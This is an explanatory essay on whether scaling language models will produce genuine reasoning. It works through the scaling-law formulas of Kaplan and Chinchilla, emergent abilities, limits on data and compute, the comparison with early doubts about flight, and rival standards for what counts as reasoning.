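# Will Scaling Language Models Produce Genuine Reasoning? The Argument and the Comparison with "Impossible" Flight

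## The claim, the comparison with flight, and the terms needed

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text, and over the years they have put more computing power and data into that training. Many people expect this growth to produce machines that reason. Others think that language models only guess the next word and so will never reason, whatever their size. A frequent reply is that experts once said much the same about flying machines.

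Tyler Austin Harper stated the doubt flatly in The Atlantic in June 2025, writing that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes the line to attack it in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). People who answer the doubt with history usually cite the Wright brothers, who flew in December 1903. *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*, from Pessimists Archive, recounts that nine weeks earlier The New York Times had suggested that a flying machine might be one to ten million years away. Scott Aaronson, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that this book about the dangers of AI also draws on the Wrights for lessons about human attitudes to technology.

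### What a language model is and how developers train it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which sit in layers. An input enters at the bottom, each layer transforms it and passes the result upwards, and the top layer gives the output. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, gives the example of a photo of a dog: the pixels go in and the breed comes out. Language models are neural networks of a type called the transformer, which engineers designed for sequences such as sentences. Each word goes in as a list of numbers. What comes out is a probability for every word in the vocabulary, namely the chance that this word comes next. (The units are really "tokens", which can be whole words or fragments of words, but nothing here turns on the difference.)

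The parameters start out random. Suppose the training text contains the phrase "the cat jumped on the", an example from *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024). The untrained network assigns probabilities to all the words in its vocabulary more or less at random. A learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that followed in the text a little more probable. It repeats this for an enormous number of passages. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text itself contains the right answers.

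Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single word it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the next word was "table", the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave "table" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Researchers average the loss over text that they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise achieve a low loss by memorising.

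Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of training text roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Scaling means increasing the parameters, the text or the compute while keeping the basic method the same.

Language models are first trained to predict the next word over a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. In her column in The Argument, Piper describes asking GPT-2, a small, old model that had only been pretrained, who was the president in 1880. Instead of answering, GPT-2 continued her sentence with invented history about a "first president ever to resign under fire", since in ordinary text a fragment like hers is more often followed by further prose than by a name. Developers therefore train the model further to treat instructions as instructions rather than as text to continue.

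They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, the Believer explains that this requires a decent starting model, because there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. If a model finds a long mathematical proof once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that one success. The rate may then rise to ten in a hundred and later to ninety, at which point harder problems come within reach.

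A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before giving 408. Each word requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain means more computation on the same question. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when answering questions rather than during training. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), says both arrived as a new way of building language models in 2024, two years after the first modern chatbots.

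These later stages complicate the complaint that a language model "just predicts the next word". Piper calls the description misleading because almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the training after pretraining. A reader replied under her column that the later stages only shift the predictions, and that nearly all the information is already in the pretrained model. People also disagree about what "language model" means. The paper that popularised the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together by probability without meaning anything, defined a language model as a system "trained on string prediction tasks". The blogger segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, points out that this has not described the leading models for years. In this report, "language model" means the whole product, a network pretrained on text and usually trained further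 to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Alexander accepts that language models are trained to predict the next word but denies that much follows from this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), he separates the process that shaped a system from what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. His example from a real model is predicting where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that the model tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare quantities. Training on prediction produced this mechanism without anyone designing it. The fact that a model was trained to predict words therefore does not establish how it predicts them. The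 example does not settle whether any of the model's internal processes deserve to be called reasoning.

### The scaling argument

With these terms the case for expecting reasoning from larger models fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. More compute and more data lower the loss.
2. Lower loss brings reasoning.
3. Scaling can continue far enough for reasoning to arrive.

Therefore, language models will come to reason if developers go on scaling them.

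Premise 1 is a generalisation from measurements, and people on both sides mostly accept it within the measured range. Premise 2 needs its own argument. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known one in a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote. He argued that to predict the next word well enough, a model has to capture the reality that led someone to write that word. Premise 3 is about resources such as money, chips and text, and whether the trend holds when developers use them.

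Critics object to different parts of the argument. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, repeats an objection he first made in 2022, that getting better at predicting words is not the same as coming to understand. This contradicts premise 2, and it would stand even if the loss kept falling forever. He adds that scaling laws, the formulas fitted to the falling loss, are observations that may stop holding, unlike the law of gravity. This second objection is to extending premise 1 into the future, which premise 3 requires. The Skeptic in Patel's dialogue attacks premise 3 more directly. He gives an estimate that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist in 2023. Someone could fully accept Sutskever's argument and still have this concern.

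### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

People often call the whole argument "the scaling hypothesis", but Bruce Rushing and Javier Gomez-Lavin usefully distinguish two meanings of the phrase.

The *weak scaling hypothesis* is the claim that a model's loss on held-out text falls predictably, following a power law, as training compute increases. It is a precise version of premise 1 and is only about prediction error, not about any ability.

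The *strong scaling hypothesis* is the claim that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take two marks of such "emergent" abilities from earlier work. The first is sharpness, meaning that an ability goes from almost undetectable in smaller models to nearly full strength in larger ones, with little in between. The second is unpredictability, meaning that it is hard to tell beforehand at what size the jump will come.

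The weak hypothesis is easy to test, in their view, because it is false if developers keep adding compute and the loss stops falling. But they find it uninteresting by itself, since nobody would care about the loss if it had no connection with what models can do. The strong hypothesis, they argue, can't be tested, because it predicts only that some ability will appear at some size, and no observation could contradict that. They would like its defenders to name the abilities in advance. They also note that tests of human intelligence work because people's results on different reasoning tasks are correlated, and nobody has shown that the same tests measure a single faculty in a machine. They don't conclude that models lack intelligence, since things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer.

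Premise 2 is slightly easier to test than the strong hypothesis in this form because it names an ability. Researchers can train larger models and look for reasoning, provided they have some agreement on what to look for. But the premise gives no size at which reasoning should appear, so a defender can answer any failure by asking for a bigger model.

### The argument from failed predictions

The reply about flying machines belongs to a different argument, which makes no mention of loss or compute.

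1. Experts declared earlier technologies impossible, heavier-than-air flight among them, and they were wrong.
2. Present doubts about reasoning in language models are relevantly like those declarations.
3. Doubts that are relevantly like mistaken ones are probably mistaken too.

Therefore, the doubts about language models are probably mistaken.

In conversation, people tend to state only premise 1 and leave the listener to supply the rest. The conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because it removes a reason for disbelief but doesn't describe how a language model would come to reason.

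Some versions of the argument cite failed predictions about AI itself, which are closer to the question than predictions about aeroplanes. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, describes a recurring pattern in which somebody announces that language models can never do something and the next version does it. The post concludes that such announcements deserve scepticism by default. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini draws the milder lesson that forecasters should keep wide margins of error, because what once seemed impossible may turn out to be possible.

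A related reply does not rely on historical cases. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 baseless, partly because nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to build a machine smarter than us. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that this standard would rule out almost any forecast of a new technology. He compares her argument to a passage by Nassim Taleb about a Stone Age thinker who cannot foresee the wheel without already knowing how to build one.

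Writers also use the comparison with flight to make other points. In *Do Airplanes Fly?*, Chris McKay uses it to argue that a machine may do what an animal does by quite different means, as the Wrights' aeroplane flew without flapping. His point is about what should count as thinking, and it would hold even if no expert had ever doubted that aeroplanes were possible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the comparison against the optimists. He likens AI research since 1956 to the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that first put people into the air, and believes human-level intelligence is still a long way off. He acknowledges that he held this belief before he found the analogy.

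### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "AI will never reason", and someone who answers "yes it will", may be talking about any of the following.

- **Machines can reason in principle.** Some physical device other than a brain could do it.
- **Language models can reason.** Systems of this particular kind could do it, or already do.
- **Scaling alone will get them there.** More parameters, data and compute are enough, with no new basic idea.

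Anyone who believes that scaling alone will make language models reason must also believe that language models can reason, and therefore that some machine can. But a person may be quite sure that machines can reason and still believe that language models never will.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport thinks machines could reason in principle. In *Will AI Succeed?* he points out that there is no generally accepted proof that cognition is not computable, although computer scientists accept such proofs for other problems. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that general machine intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they have shown it to be practically impossible with present mathematical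 techniques, but not logically impossible.

Harper denies that language models understand anything, while Piper finds it "obtuse and dishonest" to keep saying that Claude is not smart in any recognisably human sense. Part of the disagreement is over the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes three positions. Some people hold that language models have passed the test and infer that they show signs of thinking, some accept that they have passed but reject the inference, and some deny that they have passed. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites a mathematical proof that a transformer which writes out a chain of thought is capable of general reasoning, but adds that training on next-word prediction does not necessarily lead a model to that ability.

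Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus quotes this as an example of the view that scaling alone is enough. He rejects that view, though he allows that scaling may be part of the solution. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI, and Fortune (2025) reported that a majority of academics in the field seemed to agree. LeCun was speaking of human-level AI and Marcus of "artificial general intelligence", meaning a machine about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. Both involve more than reasoning, so a model could reason well about mathematics and still fall short of either.

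Many people who seem to believe in scale make a weaker claim than de Freitas did. Patel put the odds of general intelligence by 2040 at 70%, but he expected it to come from scaling combined with better algorithms and hardware. Skeptics' arguments have changed too. Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, starts with two statements OpenAI made three years apart, first that its models were good at grade-school mathematics and then that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. He objects to projecting that trend forward, because the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more.

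## Why more computing power might produce reasoning

There is extensive measured evidence that more compute and data lower a language model's loss, but much less that lower loss produces reasoning. Whether developers can keep scaling for long enough depends partly on how much text and money are available.

### Scaling laws

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the first scaling laws to 2017, when researchers found that the loss of neural networks fell along similar curves whether the task involved images, audio or text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured these curves in detail for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, using 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

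The loss followed a power law, so multiplying the parameters or the training text by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by a fixed factor too. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whatever the model's starting size, and each doubling of the text multiplied it by about 0.94. These figures hold only when nothing else is in short supply, since a huge model with very little text gains almost nothing from more parameters. The shape of the network mattered surprisingly little. A model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

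The returns diminish steeply. With a well-chosen model size, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, and at that rate halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues also saw that their formulas could not hold forever, because the loss in them shrinks towards zero and nobody can predict every word that other people will write. Two of the formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so the researchers expected the trend to break there or earlier. They had no solid theory of why the loss followed these curves.

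Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, took up the question at DeepMind with more than 400 models, the largest of which had over 16 billion parameters. Their formula has a floor built into it:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

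- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. After "the capital of France is" there is hardly anything left to guess, but after "my favourite colour is" even a perfect predictor has to spread its bets. Hoffmann and colleagues call this the "entropy of natural text".
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from having a finite number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from training on a finite amount of text. It shrinks as the text grows.

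The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by about the same factor, a little over three. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, and the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than in a run planned to end at that point. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were, which made extra text seem less useful than extra parameters.

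Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Developers adopted a rule of thumb from this result of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards.

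The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, A/Nᵃ is about 0.08 and B/Dᵇ is about 0.16. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs about 100 times as much compute. The two terms then fall to about 0.04 and 0.09, and the loss falls to about 1.81.

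A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the right token a chance of about one in seven. At 1.81, the chance is about one in six. The hundredfold increase in computing power halves the part of the loss above the floor, from about 0.25 to about 0.12. The total loss falls by a much smaller proportion because most of it cannot be removed.

These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, lacked the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The formula fitted them badly. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed that this was because the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding made the fit worse, since shortening the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 adds about 13% to the data term. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01,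 B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The lower rows go far beyond the models behind the fit, so they show what the formula implies and nothing more. The correction also shows how uncertain the floor is. Nobody can observe E directly, and the corrected value is slightly higher than the loss that the published constants give for the 700-billion-parameter model. (The standard error on E is 0.03, so the two are not flatly inconsistent.)

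The practical advice survived the correction, which implies about 20 tokens per parameter. The faulty fit had implied about 70, which conflicted with Hoffmann and colleagues' own practice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original work were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the formula under three readings of the counts and got about the same ratio each time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) nonetheless advises treating a scaling law as a local description, because the slope can differ between ranges or settings.

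The premise about loss therefore holds up well within the range that people have measured. But little loss is left to remove, which matters more for the rest of the argument. By the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size is already within about 0.16 of the floor. Any further reasoning gained by lowering loss would have to come from removing that remainder.

### From predicting text to reasoning

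Sutskever expects lower loss to produce reasoning because he thinks predicting text well requires a grasp of whatever produced it. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he asks Huang to imagine a detective novel. On the last page the detective gathers everybody together and announces that the name of the criminal is... The model has to predict the next word. It can use grammar to predict that a name comes next, and the number of times each name has appeared to predict that it is probably a main character's. To do better than that, it has to interpret the clues.

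Sutskever applies this to text in general. He describes text as "a projection of the world", in which people and events leave traces, and he thinks a more accurate predictor recovers more about those people and events. For example, he says a model trained only on text can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because enough people have written things that depend on that fact. An early OpenAI network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews contained a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. OpenAI had not trained it to do this, but tracking whether a reviewer is pleased makes the next character easier to predict.

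In another interview, Patel suggested to Sutskever that a system trained to imitate people could at best match them. Sutskever disagreed. He said a good enough model of how people think could work out what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person existed. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said from data about ordinary people.

The same argument can be made about compression. A program that predicts text can also store it in less space, by giving short codes to the tokens it expects and long codes to the surprising ones. The loss on a token is the length of its best possible code, in different units. A loss of 1.94 is about 2.8 bits per token, whereas a token from a vocabulary like Chinchilla's would take about 15 bits without prediction. If the text contains a million sums, the rule for addition takes up much less space than a list of the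 answers, so a system that compresses the text well should end up with the rule. Sutskever believes that really good compression has to extract "all the hidden secrets" in the data.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find a gap in this argument. Statistical learning theory connects good prediction of unseen data with simplicity in a technical sense, but researchers then assume that the simplest predictor must be something like a simulation of the world. Simplicity in this sense is not the same as having few parameters. The function sin(ωx) has only one parameter, ω, yet with a suitable choice of ω it can match arbitrarily long lists of yes-or-no answers.

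Other critics object that a vast collection of shallow rules could also lower the loss. In the 17 × 24 example, a model that has to predict the answer as a single three-digit number has a loss of about 6.8 if it spreads its probability evenly over all 900 possibilities. Two shallow rules narrow these down. The last digit must be 8, because 7 × 4 ends in 8, and the answer must be somewhere near 20 × 20. If the model spreads its probability evenly over only the numbers from 350 to 450 that end in 8, ten are left and the loss drops to about 2.3. The rules therefore remove two-thirds of the loss without multiplying 17 by 24.

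A large network might contain millions of rules like these, each covering a small set of cases, and its output could sound thoughtful most of the time. In the extreme case, a table of written passages would also predict better as it grew, and nobody would say that the table reasons. The history of computer chess gives this worry some support. Many people once thought a machine would need something like human strategic ideas to play as well as a person, but massive search proved to be enough.

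The example also supports Sutskever's argument. Shallow rules only reduce the loss to 2.3. To remove the rest, a model has to multiply or to have memorised the answer, and memorising soon becomes impractical. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that reliably predicts products it has never seen must be doing something equivalent to multiplication. Defenders can also question the contrast between rules and reasoning, since human intelligence may itself consist of many simple rules working together. The critics' main doubt is whether such rules would carry over to unfamiliar problems. The loss on ordinary text does not measure this, because it does not show how a model behaves outside its training data.

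The average loss is also a poor guide here because a large improvement in reasoning can barely change it. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on reasoning, and that a model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.002. There is room for many such improvements in the last 0.16, which is why Kaplan and colleagues thought that even a small step towards the floor could make a large difference to what a model can do. But training would reward slightly better comma placement just as much if it lowered the average by the same amount, so there is no guarantee that reasoning would improve first.

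Hoffmann and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 collections tested. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it averaged more than seven points higher, and in elementary mathematics it scored 41.5% against Gopher's 33.6%. Yet it did slightly worse than Gopher in formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%) and college mathematics (32% against 37%). Those two subjects have only about a hundred questions each, so the drops may be due to chance. Chinchilla was also much smaller, and perhaps some kinds of reasoning depend on size as well as on loss. Either way, these figures fit poorly with the view that every reduction in loss brings a little more reasoning.

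Research on the internal workings of models gives some support to Sutskever's view. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work on the board game Othello, which found that a language model had formed an internal picture of the board and used it to choose moves. A model relying only on rules about which move tends to follow which would not need that picture. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin caution that little research has yet examined how a model's complexity changes during training, which is what the compression argument is about.

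There is less evidence about what scale itself changes inside a model. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one as each wrote out chains of thought. On legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the model's internal states fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It stayed at 501 on mathematics and hardly changed on science. Scale may reorganise some kinds of reasoning and not others. But the study compared only two models, from different releases, and this measure doesn't show whether their answers were right.

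### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Since the loss falls smoothly, one might expect abilities to grow smoothly too. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that they might not. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, whose steady growth gives no hint of the particular inventions behind it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount, they included logical argument, understanding of sports and understanding of figures of speech, all in a Google model called LaMDA. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think this definition of an emergent ability too broad, since it would make a child's speech emergent as well.)

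A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers had scored the answers. In Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's account, they looked at arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT models. The usual score was accuracy, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. The jump disappeared when they instead used token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable score.

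Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the chance for one token raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
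| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A researcher who plotted the middle column for larger and larger models might report that arithmetic had appeared suddenly, even though the right-hand column would show the same models making steadily fewer mistakes.

The middle column is the one that matters to somebody who needs the sum, because an answer with one wrong digit is wrong. So the new abilities are real, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's result undermines the idea that nobody could have predicted them. The same multiplication applies to chains of reasoning. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never catches its own mistakes, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in each step can therefore take long arguments from mostly failing to mostly working, which is one fairly concrete way lower loss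 could produce reasoning.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that nobody can test the strong scaling hypothesis, mostly because emergent abilities are unpredictable. They compare the hypothesis with cognitive science, where researchers such as James McClelland also hold that abilities emerge from many simple units. But cognitive scientists start with abilities people are known to have and build models to explain them, and those models can fail.

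Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think that naming the ability in advance would not remove all of the difficulty, because the tests may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. They mention reports that gave GPT-4 an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. They consider these scores practically meaningless because the models' results lacked the correlation that people's results show. They see a better case for testing whether apes understand what others are thinking, since apes evolved to cooperate and compete with each other. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publish their predictions before running an experiment and use several kinds of score.

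These are sensible demands, but calling the strong hypothesis untestable as it stands may go too far. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested it for one named ability, arithmetic, by checking whether the ability really arrived in a jump, and the hypothesis did badly. It is untestable only when it names no ability. Someone who wants to defend the step from loss to reasoning could drop the claim that abilities appear unexpectedly, choose a score that improves gradually, and forecast the result for a model that nobody has trained yet.

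### Whether scaling can go on

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, believe that the small exponents in the scaling laws already rule out large gains in reliability. They compare language models with scientific simulations such as Monte Carlo, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. The error in a Monte Carlo simulation falls with the square root of the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples. For language models they assume an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous. The same improvement would then take ten billion times the parameters or data. They conclude that reaching scientific standards by scaling is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

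They give the example of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that relied on sheer size and pretraining. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-4o. They judge that it wrote better and expressed more empathy, but was not substantially better at mathematics or science.

They treat the loss as if it were an error, though they concede that it is not quite one. Mispredicting a word often does no harm, especially in the middle of a chain of thought that the model can revise. Pushing the loss too low can even make a model worse. They also leave out models trained to reason at length, a large omission because those are the models developers now use for mathematics.

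Coveney and Succi take their exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, whose formulas have no floor, so the exponents describe the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the exponents apply only to the part above the floor, and they are three to four times larger. With the corrected constants, cutting that part to a tenth of what it is for a model of Chinchilla's size would take about 650 times the parameters and 650 times the text, or about 400,000 times the compute. This is a huge increase, but far smaller than the figures that follow from an exponent of 0.1 or less. Huang told Sutskever in 2023 that the computation behind his models had grown about a millionfold in ten years.

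Text looks like the tighter limit. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens multiplied by 650 is about 900 trillion. In the same conversation, Huang mentioned an estimate he was unsure of, that the world had 4 to 20 trillion useful tokens to train on. Sutskever thought there was probably more data than people realised. Even so, by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 292 trillion.

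The older advice made the shortage less visible. Kaplan and colleagues thought that 100 times the compute called for only about 3.5 times as much text, and they wrote that big models might matter more than big data. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule calls for ten times as much text. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss no lower than about 1.89, however large the model. Making both the model and the text ten times larger would give almost exactly the same loss. The formula assumes that each passage is used only once in training, so it doesn't estimate what developers might gain by repeating text.

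A firm limit is harder to calculate for electricity and money. Coveney and Succi note that companies are reopening nuclear reactors and planning new ones to supply their data centres. They estimate that large language models use about a hundred million times the 20 watts that a human brain uses. The present method is therefore very wasteful compared with a brain, but this doesn't show at what point companies would have to stop. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview from late 2025, Patel speaks of society investing 1% of GDP in AI. A hundredfold increase in that spending would take all of GDP. Much of any further hundredfold increase in compute would therefore have to come from cheaper computation, or from companies spending a larger share of their existing budgets on a single model.

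By the time of that interview, Sutskever had changed his emphasis. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies saw pretraining as a low-risk investment because more data and compute reliably gave a better model. Now, he said, the data was clearly finite and the scale already very large, and he did not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. Companies had begun to put much of their compute into reinforcement learning instead, which he was reluctant to call scaling.

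Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and wins. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He thought current models resemble the first student, only more so. This comes close to the objection about shallow rules, even though Sutskever gave the best-known argument on the other side. He still expects neural networks to overcome this weakness. When Patel suggested that one proposed improvement to their training might be too difficult for a network to learn, Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

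## What would count as genuine reasoning

The student in Sutskever's example who practises for 10,000 hours gets the answers right, but people could still disagree about how much of that is reasoning and how much is memory. Similarly, two people may agree that a language model's answer is correct but disagree about whether the model reasoned, because they want different kinds of evidence.

Four standards come up again and again. They give different verdicts on a pocket calculator, on a student who has memorised fifty proofs word for word, and on a language model that proves a new theorem by a route no mathematician had tried. (The model is hardly imaginary any more, given OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem.)

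| Standard | Evidence | Calculator | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable success on new problems | Scores on unseen problems | Passes, in arithmetic only | Fails | Passes if it can do it again |
| The right internal process | A look inside the system | Depends on what "right" means | Fails | Unknown until somebody looks |
| Written steps that produce the answer | Whether changing a step changes the answer | Writes no steps | Fails | Unknown, even if the proof is valid |
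| Understanding grounded in the world | Contact with the things the words are about | Fails | Passes | Disputed |

### Right answers to new problems

A calculator can correctly multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, so if success on new problems is enough for reasoning, it reasons about arithmetic. Most people today don't want to say that, but people used to be less sure. Hayes and Ford recall in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that Pascal's calculating machine astonished European academics because arithmetic was an intellectual ability few people had. Even during the Second World War, people treated fast mental calculation as evidence of talent.

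Perhaps people withdraw the word "reasoning" from anything a machine learns to do. Or perhaps they discovered that a short fixed procedure is enough for multiplication. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig draw the general lesson from cases like this that our first guess about the mental processes behind a behaviour is often wrong. Someone who likes this standard but wants to exclude the calculator can also require the system to succeed on many kinds of problem.

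The student fails as soon as the question changes. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of them, multiplying them together and adding 1. The result must have a prime factor, which can't be on the list because dividing by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The student can recite this proof. Suppose the student is then asked to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. Nearly the same idea works if you multiply the product by 4 and subtract 1 instead of adding 1. Someone who understands Euclid's proof has a fair chance of finding this change, while the student has almost none.

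The model has succeeded on a problem whose answer nobody could have memorised. But one theorem is one success, and before calling the model reliable one would want to know how many other problems it tried. (Human mathematicians fail at most open problems too.)

The Turing test also judges a system by what it does, but Hayes and Ford think it is a bad experiment. The result depends on how clever the judge is. The test can't measure partial progress, because a contestant has to be convincing almost all the time. Since the judge must pick one contestant as the machine, plenty of people would fail. A machine also has to hide any ability that exceeds a person's. The winning program in one contest sometimes mistyped a word and then backspaced to correct it at human speed, which has nothing to do with solving problems.

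### How the answer came about

Anyone who defines genuine reasoning by the internal process has to say which processes qualify. A calculator does better than most people if reasoning only requires applying valid rules one after another, but it fails if the system must also choose which rules to apply.

Requiring deliberate, step-by-step inference would be too strict. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a chess grandmaster doesn't work out the right move but just sees that the position requires it. Russell and Norvig answer that a thought process can exist without being open to introspection, and that Dreyfus never explains how the right move gets into the grandmaster's head. Likewise, a neural network could be reasoning even if its workings look nothing like a textbook derivation. Researchers can investigate those workings, as they did in the Othello study mentioned earlier. The unfamiliar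 route to the new theorem makes it unlikely that the model copied a proof, but researchers would still have to examine its internals to learn what it did instead.

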